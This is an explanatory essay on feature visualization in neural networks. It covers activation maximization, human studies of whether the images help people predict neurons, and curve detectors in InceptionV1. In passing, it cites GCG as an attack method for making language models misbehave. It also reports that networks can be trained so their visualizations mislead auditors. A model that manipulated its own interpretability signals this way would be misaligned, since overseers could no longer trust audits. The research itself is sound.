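A picture with only two pixels shows how gradient ascent can favour fine detail over coarse. Suppose a neuron has activation x₁ − 0.8x₂ and the picture starts as a uniform grey, with x₁ = x₂ = 0. The gradient is (1, −0.8), so a step of size 1 brightens the first pixel to 1 and darkens the second to −0.8. The coarse part of the picture is s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is proportional to the average brightness, and the fine part is d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is proportional to the difference between the pixels. The activation's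 derivative is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 with respect to s and 1.8/√2 ≈ 1.27 with respect to d, so gradient ascent changes d nine times as much as s.

If we instead write d = 0.1u, the program adjusts s and u. The derivative for u is about 0.127, a tenth of the one for d. When u moves by 0.127, d moves by only 0.0127, because the factor of 0.1 applies a second time. But s still moves by 0.14, so the average changes about 11 times as much as the difference. The pixels become roughly 0.109 and 0.091, and both get brighter. The activation rises by only 0.036 in this step, compared with 1.64 before, but the program can take larger steps to compensate.

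For a full picture, the Fourier transform replaces s and d. It describes the picture as a sum of waves, from very broad to very fine. Natural pictures contain much more broad variation than fine variation, so the 2017 method scales the waves to match, with the smallest factors for the finest waves. It makes a similar correction for colour, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

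Preconditioning changes the coordinates of the search without ruling out any image or changing which one is best, but it can change which local maximum the program reaches. The article leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images. Activations kept rising with many more steps, so the search had not finished, which fits the idea that preconditioning only adds speed. But it also reduced the noise without any other remedy, which fits the idea that it favours smoother images.

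### The 2017 recipe

For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* ran 2,560 steps in these coordinates with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, was 0.05. At every step the program also transformed the picture, in this order:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
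3. Rescale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

In March 2018 the group released its code as Lucid, a free library based on Mordvintsev's programs. It announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with notebooks that ran in a web browser, so anyone could reproduce the article's images by clicking a button. The library and notebooks made the technique easy to try on other networks.

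Researchers still use activation maximization on vision models. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) starts from the plain gradient step of 2009. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, a newer method that extends the Fourier idea by holding the strength of every wave constant and optimizing only the phases, meaning how the waves line up. The paper says this keeps the image within the range of natural images. That claim seems too strong, because random noise can have the same wave strengths as a photograph.

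### When one image misleads

A good image can still be misleading about what a neuron detects. Neuron 143 of mixed4a in InceptionV1 seems to respond to the texture of fur, but the standard method produced an image with two eyes and edges that curved only downwards, which might suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then optimized several images together, with a reward for making them different. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. Real images that activated the neuron supported the fur interpretation, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

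The reward is called the diversity term. For each image, the program first computes a table G with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) · a_j(p).

An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, wherever in the picture those places are. Earlier work on copying artistic style had used such tables to describe the style of a painting. The program writes each table as one long vector and compares the images in pairs:

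C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖),

where *a* and *b* now number the images. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for images with the same mix of textures and 0 for images that activate entirely different channels. Maximizing C together with the activation pushes the images apart, though each still has to activate the neuron.

For a neuron in mixed5a, this produced several kinds of ball. But the technique is crude. Pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and it won't neatly separate footballs from golf balls. Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody knows how different the images should be, or by what measure. They describe other ways to get variety, such as starting from the average of a group of similar photographs or activating a second neuron at the same time. Optimizing for "candle" with "castle" and then for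 "candle" with "piano" gives two quite different pictures of candles.

Even a varied set of generated images shows only what activates a neuron very strongly. Dataset examples can also show what activates it moderately, which is why the article used them to check its interpretation of neuron 143. Some neurons, such as one that responds to cats and cars, don't seem to have a single theme. Clear images also might not help people predict what a neuron will do, and researchers later ran experiments to test whether they do.

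### Trying the same thing with text

A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token is halfway between "green" and "red". Random text therefore can't change gradually into a meaningful sentence. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a program can run gradient ascent on those numbers. But it usually ends at numbers that don't correspond to any token, and replacing them with the nearest token can lose much of the activation.

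Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, searched for text that would activate a chosen neuron in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They filled each position with a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forced the mixture towards a single token. They started from real sentences that already activated the neuron strongly, but the program often failed to improve on them. In one run, "hands" was the best word for one position, but the program had reduced its weight almost to zero early on and could not raise it again. In another case, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings. A gradient can't lead to a token like that if nothing near it raises the activation.

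The same technique worked fairly well when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, so a broken setup alone doesn't explain their difficulty with single neurons.

More successful methods came from research on attacking language models. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a technique for finding text that makes a model misbehave. It always works with real tokens and uses the gradient only to guess which replacements are worth trying. For a text t of n tokens that gives a neuron the activation f(t), their method maximizes

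f(t) + (λ/n) · Σ log P(next token | tokens so far).

The second term favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, and λ sets its weight. This term serves the same purpose as a learned prior for images. The right value of λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the program keeps eight texts and scores each with a different value. In every round it makes 32 variants of each text, changing one token in each variant, and keeps the best. Testing 76,800 variants over 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

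One search on Pythia-12B, an open language model, looked for text that activates a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". It found that the neuron also responds to "exmaple", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and very strongly to combinations such as "ie for example", which hardly anyone writes. The search's strongest activations were around 10, and its texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the most activating, equally natural passages from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs, so one run could easily miss what the neuron detects. Many unrelated texts also activated the neuron at levels below 5. For another neuron, even the most activating texts had no clear theme.

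Newer work mostly targets the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 such features from two models. For 95% of them, Thompson's method produced text that met a fluency limit and activated the feature more than the best dataset example did. However, the limit allowed text far less predictable than Thompson and colleagues would have counted as normal. Some results were still informative. Dataset examples suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but Thompson's method got higher activations with famous people from the past.

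In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) start with text to which the model assigns high probability, then improve several separate groups of candidates by swapping tokens. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and a higher activation than Thompson's method on 79%. They also found that tokens the gradient ranked near the top were hardly more likely to help than tokens ranked lower, although the few very large improvements tended to come from the top.

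Cardoso and colleagues also found that fluency mattered less than others had assumed. Three raters, one of them an author, scored how clearly texts for 60 features showed what each feature detects. GCG's output is usually gibberish, but its most activating texts nearly always showed the pattern, and a fluency penalty didn't improve the ratings. With images, by contrast, unconstrained optimization gives strong activations but meaningless static. However, the raters had already seen an explanation and real examples of each feature, so they only had to recognize a known pattern in the gibberish, which is much easier than discovering one.

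Most researchers who study language models search datasets instead. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they run a large body of text through the model, keep the passages that activate a feature most, and sometimes cut the words that don't affect the activation. They then summarize what the passages have in common, often using another language model. One pass over the text covers thousands of features. ADAPT needs about 80 seconds for each feature, so a set of 16,000, the size Cardoso and colleagues used for a single layer, would take one graphics processor about 15 days. For a single feature, ADAPT is faster than a pass over the text, and it may find a trigger like "exmaple" that a dataset hardly contains.

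## Do these images help people predict a neuron?

For years, researchers judged feature visualizations mostly by looking at them. In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos objected in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that an attractive picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it. Their example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's answer. Several methods for making these maps produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps emphasized edges, which people also notice, so they looked right even when the weights were random. Leavitt and Morcos advised their colleagues to "question their 'wow'" and to run controlled experiments with people.

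One such experiment asks people to predict what a network will do, with and without the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the difference explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

A group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, began running experiments of this kind on feature visualization in 2020.

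### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the 2017 method on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that produced very low activations. The references were either all synthetic or all photographs from ImageNet. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that strongly activated the channel, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

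In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. Without references they were close to chance, so the synthetic images improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the photographs by about 40. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and 3.7 seconds faster on average when they answered correctly. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and had not expected them to do better. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

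Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Participants were only slightly more accurate on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This partly vindicates the 2017 article, since critics had suspected that published examples were unusually easy to interpret.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the questions also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people mainly want to know how a network handles real pictures. That is a good answer for everyday use, but an auditor also cares about unusual inputs, which this test leaves out. The researchers designed the task to be as easy as possible, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score.

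Participants could also do better than chance on this task without informative examples of what strongly activates the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. Participants could still look at the weakly activating references and rule out whichever photograph resembled them. This doesn't explain why photographs helped more than synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues got the same order when they showed only strongly activating references. With a single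 reference image, for example, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

### Covering part of a picture

Supporters of feature visualization argue that synthetic images show what causes a neuron to activate, while photographs may show only things that correlate with its activation. A task where people choose between two photographs hardly tests this claim. Someone who wrongly thinks that a feather neuron detects birds will still do well, because feathers and birds nearly always appear together.

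In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test on which people should do better if they know what causes a channel of InceptionV1 to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, about a sixth of the picture. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

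The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared five conditions, with 50 participants in each:

| References shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs; photographs blurred outside the most important patch; or five photographs with four synthetic images | 66–67% |

Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores.

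People reached 60% without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter for any neuron. Someone who knows nothing about the neuron can score 63% by always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, or by always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer region, such as sky. People who saw the synthetic images scored about four points higher than that.

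This experiment did not support the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs, but the test was coarse. A square that size can hide a bird's whole head, so the test can't distinguish a neuron that responds to beaks from one that responds to eyes. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed patch limits precision. They also tested only 18 channels, and accuracy varied a lot between channels.

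Another reply is that nobody meant synthetic images to stand alone. *Feature Visualization* used dataset examples to check its interpretations, and warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The mixed condition in 2021 showed participants both kinds of image together, which didn't help them. However, they took about four to nine seconds per trial and never saw any weights. A researcher studying a circuit can take days, form a guess from a synthetic image and then check whether the weights from earlier neurons fit it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the images are useful for that.

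### Whether better models are easier to read

Olah had expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by giving the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people. The task covered 767 units in nine models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some models were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

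The visualization settings from 2017 suited GoogLeNet but often failed on other models, so the researchers tuned them separately for each unit. They looked for the strongest diversity term that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. They left the vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they couldn't find a visualization method for those models that they could justify.

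With photographs as references, people were right roughly 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs looked slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model tested with both, and they helped less as classifiers became more accurate.

These results came from the most extreme photographs. For two models, the researchers then used slightly less extreme ones, taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile. That is still a strong response, since only about 12,000 pictures in a collection of 1.2 million would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly, but very little about how it responds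 to other images.

Colin and colleagues showed that the 2023 ranking of models is unreliable because the loophole helps people more on some networks than on others. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32, a transformer, 80%. But the transformer scored about 27 points above its own baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. This correction favours the newer design, so the finding of no progress is less secure.

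If the clearer concepts in better models are spread over many neurons, testing neurons one at a time would also miss the improvement. This is a version of Filan's objection to the curve. Colin and colleagues addressed both problems in their main study. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and gave 377 participants tasks that couldn't be solved by eliminating a wrong photograph. For each feature, a participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. One task was to click on the place in a new photograph where the feature would appear. A score of 50 is chance level.

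| Model | Training | Score for clicking |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86 |
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71 |

The four lowest-ranked models are foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They classify ImageNet pictures more accurately than the two older models, but participants found their features harder to locate. The ranking was similar when participants described the features in words. DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking, yet participants were most confident about their descriptions of its features. Leavitt and Morcos had warned about this false sense of understanding.

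Colin and colleagues found that neither classification accuracy nor their two other measures of ability predicted interpretability across the six models. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. The best predictor was how tightly a feature's activation concentrated in one part of the picture.

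The evidence so far gives no reason to expect that tools that worked on InceptionV1 will get easier to use on stronger vision models. These results could still fit Olah's curve, because he expected interpretability to fall again once a model's concepts became alien to people, and Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features. But the curve predicts very little if its peak can be moved to fit any result.

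### Whether a network treats the images like photographs

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) used no human participants and instead compared how InceptionV1 processes synthetic images and photographs. It used synthetic images for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

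For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They scaled the results so that pairs of photographs from the same category averaged 1 and pairs from different categories averaged 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so by this measure a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was. The score rose only in the last third.

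Some difference is reasonable, since a synthetic image should leave out the sofa and carpet that come with real cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for simple features such as edges. But the middle layers detect parts of objects, and an image that explains how the network recognizes cats ought to activate the units for those parts. They conclude that the images don't explain how the network processes photographs. That seems a little too strong for hidden neurons, because they tested images for whole categories, and a curve neuron near the input has far fewer layers before it in which the processing of synthetic images and photographs could diverge.

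They also proved limits on what anyone can infer from the most and least activating images. A neuron that looks at just two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), shows the problem. Compare

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The neurons f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so perfect visualizations of them would be identical. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The visualizations show the sign of each weight but not its size.

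Someone who always guesses halfway between a neuron's minimum and maximum activation will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. No such method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the reader knows that the activation never decreases as the inputs increase. A guarantee becomes possible under very restrictive conditions, for example if the activation is a straight-line function of a single input, because two points determine the line.

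These are worst-case results. Trained networks may be easier to predict on photographs than the worst function that fits the same two images, and the participants in Tübingen did beat chance. The argument also applies to the photographs that activate a neuron most, because they are extreme cases just as synthetic images are.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations showed patterns unrelated to how the networks handled ordinary pictures, with almost no loss of accuracy. They doubted that anyone would do this soon, but the result means a regulator can't rely on feature visualization to audit a network that someone else trained. Dataset examples don't solve the problem, since other researchers have shown that people can manipulate those too. Geirhos and colleagues advised using the images to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always combining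 them with other methods.

### Newer ways of making the images

These criticisms mostly concern the 2017 method, so better images might help people more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which adjusts only how the waves that make up a picture line up, to make the technique work on large modern networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covering test with 174 participants, where the choice of visualization method made a significant difference to accuracy. However, the units tested were categories in the output layer, and an image that people recognize as a dog is an easy clue to a unit for dogs.

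*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs, or patches of them, that strongly activate a neuron. Instead of maximizing the neuron's activation, it then adjusts a picture until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those the photographs produce. For hidden neurons, it gives more weight to the channels that contribute most to the neuron, so that grass doesn't appear in the image for a beak neuron.

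They also measured how often a network assigned an image made to represent a category to that category. ResNet-50 did so for 21% of the images made with the 2017 method, 29% of those made with MACO, and 99.9% of those made with VITAL. Apparently an image made to raise the score for "tiger" can raise another category's score even more.

In a covering test with 42 participants and nine hidden neurons from ResNet-50, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. The sample is small, and people had scored only 67% with the 2017 method on InceptionV1, so the results depend heavily on the choice of network, neurons and pictures. The test also compared synthetic images only with each other. VITAL starts from photographs that activate the neuron, and the test doesn't show whether people learn anything from its images that they couldn't learn from those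 photographs. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little confidence in some of the images for hidden neurons.

Researchers still don't agree on how to evaluate such images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features of image generators, relies on visual inspection because "there is still no accepted metric for human interpretability". It presents each synthetic image next to dataset examples and the results of steering, which means changing a feature's strength while the generator runs and observing the output. This combination is closer to what supporters of the 2017 method recommended than anything the Tübingen group tested.

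### What a visualization is evidence for

A feature visualization is good evidence for the narrow claim that this picture strongly activates this neuron. Anyone can check that by running the picture through the network. The picture can also refute a theory about what the neuron detects, even if no photograph in the dataset does.

A feature visualization is much weaker evidence about how a neuron normally behaves than about what activates it most. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random static. Suppose its activation measures how probable a picture is when every pixel varies randomly around grey with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable picture is plain grey, so a perfect visualization would show plain grey. But a typical picture of static, with 150,528 random numbers, lies at a distance of about √150,528 ≈ 388 from plain grey,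 and practically none lie near it. The visualization would correctly show the maximum, but someone relying on it would be badly misled about what the neuron detects.

An image also can't show that a neuron matters to the network. Leavitt and Morcos describe experiments where neurons that clearly favoured one category were no more important for accuracy than neurons with no obvious preference. They had also trained networks to avoid having neurons that favour one category, and accuracy hardly fell and sometimes improved. These results leave open whether InceptionV1's most carefully studied neurons matter, because a neuron for curves can be useful to many categories without favouring any of them.

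*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses curves to illustrate how a claim about neurons could become easier to refute. "We should find neurons that respond to curves" is a weak hypothesis, because finding some reveals little about what the network does with them. A stronger hypothesis predicts that removing those neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing neurons more selective for curves will reduce it more. It also specifies which result would favour a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons. According to the paper, research on causes and mechanisms inside networks comes closer to this standard than most interpretability work, although many of its hypotheses are still only weakly or moderately falsifiable. In an experiment like the one on curves, a visualization helps a researcher choose which neurons to remove, and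 the change in accuracy is the evidence.

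## Ten neurons that detect curves

A picture of what activates a neuron most can't show by itself what the neuron detects, so the Clarity team looked for other kinds of evidence. They gathered the most evidence on ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. It responds a little more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or if short lines stick out from the curve like the marks around a clock face. The team spent the most time on one of the ten, called 3b:379.

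### Why the team chose curves

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons detected meaningful features. Some had found neurons that seemed to detect eyes, heads or cars, and treated this as unremarkable. Sceptics thought networks might rely mostly on textures, or on patterns too faint for people to see. They also suspected that researchers had misread some neurons, for example by mistaking a fur detector for a dog detector.

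In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues deliberately made strong claims. They said that features are the basic units of a network and that each one corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. They also thought that people could study circuits rigorously, and many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. They compared their three claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, but they thought stating a bold claim was useful even if it might turn out to be false.

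Curves were a convenient test of this position. Most researchers already accepted that the first layer of a classifier contains edge detectors, and a curve detector is only a modest step further. Anyone can draw a curve with an exact orientation and radius, but it is much harder to draw a dog's ear that precisely. The neurons are also only a few layers from the input, so the team could trace their connections back to the pixels. Even so, detecting curves in ordinary photographs is difficult, and classical computer vision arguably never solved it. Because curves are a favourable case, a sceptic can accept the result and still doubt that a neuron much deeper in the network detects dogs.

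Saying that a neuron "detects curves" can mean several things, so the team made four separate claims:

- Causality: the curve itself activates the neuron, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to curves with a wide range of radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no second, unrelated function.
- Family: together, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

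### How the neurons respond to pictures

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and recommends the same seven for testing other neurons. Four rely on how the neurons respond to synthetic images, photographs, drawings and rotated pictures. The other three rely on weights: how earlier neurons produce the response, how later neurons use it, and whether a person can write a similar circuit by hand.

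When the team optimized images to activate each of the ten neurons, they always got curves, even with the diversity term, which rewards images for differing from each other. They took this as evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, since gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation. They also took it as evidence that the neurons have no second function. But these images show only what produces the strongest responses, so the team also studied ordinary pictures.

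Before ReLU removes the negative values, the average activation of 3b:379 is about −200. It is above zero in about 11% of cases, and higher activations are exponentially rarer. The team sampled pictures across the full range of activations. The highest activations came from curves that matched the neuron's visualization, and weak positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines or pictures without curves. The most negative ones came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

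Many of the most activating pictures were of clocks, so a reader might wonder whether 3b:379 detects clocks. The team checked this with attribution. If w_i(d) is the weight from neuron *i* of mixed3a at offset *d*, that neuron's contribution to the activation at position *p* is

w_i(d) · a_i(p + d).

The contributions and the bias add up to the activation before ReLU, apart from the effect of one ReLU inside the bottleneck branch, which the team left out of its weight calculations. The team then generated an image that would activate the same mixed3a neurons in the same proportions. For the clocks, this image showed the curve of the rim.

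Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and pictures with no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, although the neuron also responded to many pictures in which he had seen no curve. Attribution showed subtle curves in many of these, and the team suggested that 3b:379 was better than a person at finding curves.

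That may be true, but the check isn't fully independent. The attribution images show what excites the contributing neurons in mixed3a, and many of those are themselves early curve detectors. If an early curve detector responded to a patch of noise by mistake, the attribution image would still show a curve. Cammarata was also the only person who labelled the pictures. He had helped develop the theory he was testing, and after hundreds of pictures he began to see afterimages of curves. A second labeller who didn't know the theory would have made the labels more convincing.

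Once the sample was adjusted for how common each activation level is, most of the pictures labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the neuron stays at zero for 8,900 of 10,000 pictures and responds strongly to 10. If someone mislabels 1% of the 8,900 as curves, those 89 errors outnumber the strong responses by about nine to one.

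To avoid this problem, the team weighted each case by its activation, so that one activation of 800 counted as much as eight activations of 100. The share of the neuron's total output that comes from pictures with label *c* is then

Σ_a a · P(a) · P(c | a) / Σ_a a · P(a),

where P(a) is how often activation *a* occurs and P(c | a) is the proportion of pictures at that level with the label. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the total. The team considered this consistent with a curve detector, and put the rest down to wrong labels and noisy pictures. But it leaves 45% of the output without a confirmed explanation, so purity is less secure than the other claims. *Zoom In* also says that its arguments don't fully exclude a rare second kind of trigger.

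### Drawn and rotated curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the exact radius of every curve, so the team drew its own curves and varied one property at a time, a standard method in neuroscience. The most effective drawings had the same orientation and curvature as the visualizations, and activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average over the dataset. Changing the colours or filling in the shapes made little difference, which is the strongest evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general.

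The team also drew angles to test whether the neurons would respond to any shape that points the right way. An angle produced some response when one of its sides ran along the neuron's preferred curve, and a stronger one when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding the corner made the response even stronger. The neurons also respond a little to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is a curve with infinite radius.

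To test whether the neurons form a family, the team gradually rotated photographs that activated one of them. As that neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. The claim that the ten cover every orientation was only approximately true, because plots of their responses against orientation had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team noted that mixed3b also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

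The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The team saw the same sensitivity in edge detectors as early as the second layer. The drawings varied only those two properties, while an attacker could change every pixel. A description such as "detects curves facing up and left" can therefore be right about nearly all pictures and still fail on one designed to break it.

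### Reading the circuit from the weights

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. The first layer detects edges at exact positions. The second combines them into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and don't depend on which side is darker. The third has detectors for short lines and tiny curves, and mixed3a combines these into early curve detectors. Mixed3b then combines the early curve detectors with line detectors to form the ten neurons.

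The weights from an early curve detector to a mixed3b neuron form a 5×5 grid. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace out the curve. Wherever the early detector responds to a small piece of curve running in the right direction along this path, it excites the mixed3b neuron. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path.

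A simplified neuron for arches (∩) shows what these weights do. It has inputs from one early detector for arches and one for bowls (∪), at three points along the arch: left, top and right. The arch detector has a weight of +1 at each point, the bowl detector has −1, and the bias is −1.5:

activation = max(0, arch_left + arch_top + arch_right − bowl_left − bowl_top − bowl_right − 1.5).

| Picture | Arch detector (left, top, right) | Bowl detector (left, top, right) | Before ReLU | Activation |
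|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete arch | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Arch without its left end | 0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Straight line across the top | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Wavy texture | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |

Because of the bias, a single piece of curve doesn't activate the neuron, and an incomplete arch activates it only weakly, as do the imperfect curves in the dataset. The negative weights matter most for the wavy texture, which without them would produce an activation of 1.1, the same as the complete arch.

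Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the team called these responses echoes. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes, and negative weights may also explain this difference. In the simplified neuron, a bowl might slightly activate the arch detector, but it would activate the bowl detector more and so inhibit the neuron overall.

The real weights have more detail. If an early detector is turned slightly to one side, its weights are often larger on the part of the curve it matches best. Later layers use the ten neurons in detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors of every orientation, each at the matching place around the circle.

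*Zoom In* reports no sign in the weights that anything besides curves activates these neurons, but it also says that many smaller weights remain unexplained. Each may have little effect, but a curve neuron has thousands of weights, and small effects can add up. So the circuit explains well why a clear curve activates the neuron, but it is weaker evidence that nothing else does.

### Understanding one neuron and rotating it

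If the arch neuron's weights turn by 90 degrees, and each input switches to the early detector that has also turned by 90 degrees, the result is a neuron for curves that open to one side. The ten real neurons are approximately related in this way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, a term from the mathematics of symmetry. A function *f* is equivariant if

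f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation *g* in some set. Here *x* is a picture, *f* lists the activations of the ten neurons at one point, and *g* is a rotation. If the neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart. Turning the picture by 36 degrees would then move every activation one place along the list.

This symmetry makes the weights much easier to understand. Ten early curve detectors connect to ten later ones through 100 grids of weights. If the symmetry were exact, pairs of neurons whose orientations differ by the same angle would share the same grid, only rotated, so a researcher would need to study only ten. Other families show different symmetries. Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees because a line looks the same upside down, some colour detectors come in a range of hues, and deeper layers contain many mirror-image pairs of neurons.

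The same article describes a test of the idea. The researchers trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and constrained half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be unaffected by rotation. They didn't tune it, and its accuracy was very poor, but its version of mixed3b still contained counterparts of the curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur. The researchers counted this as a successful prediction. It suggests that the families weren't just a convenient way to sort neurons, although the researchers present the match as a comparison of visualizations, which leaves room for wishful thinking.

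Real families aren't perfectly symmetrical. Olah and colleagues chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing for their main example, and they warn that some neurons in a family may depart from the pattern. Someone who studies one neuron and assumes the others match could miss these differences. Finding the families also took a lot of manual work.

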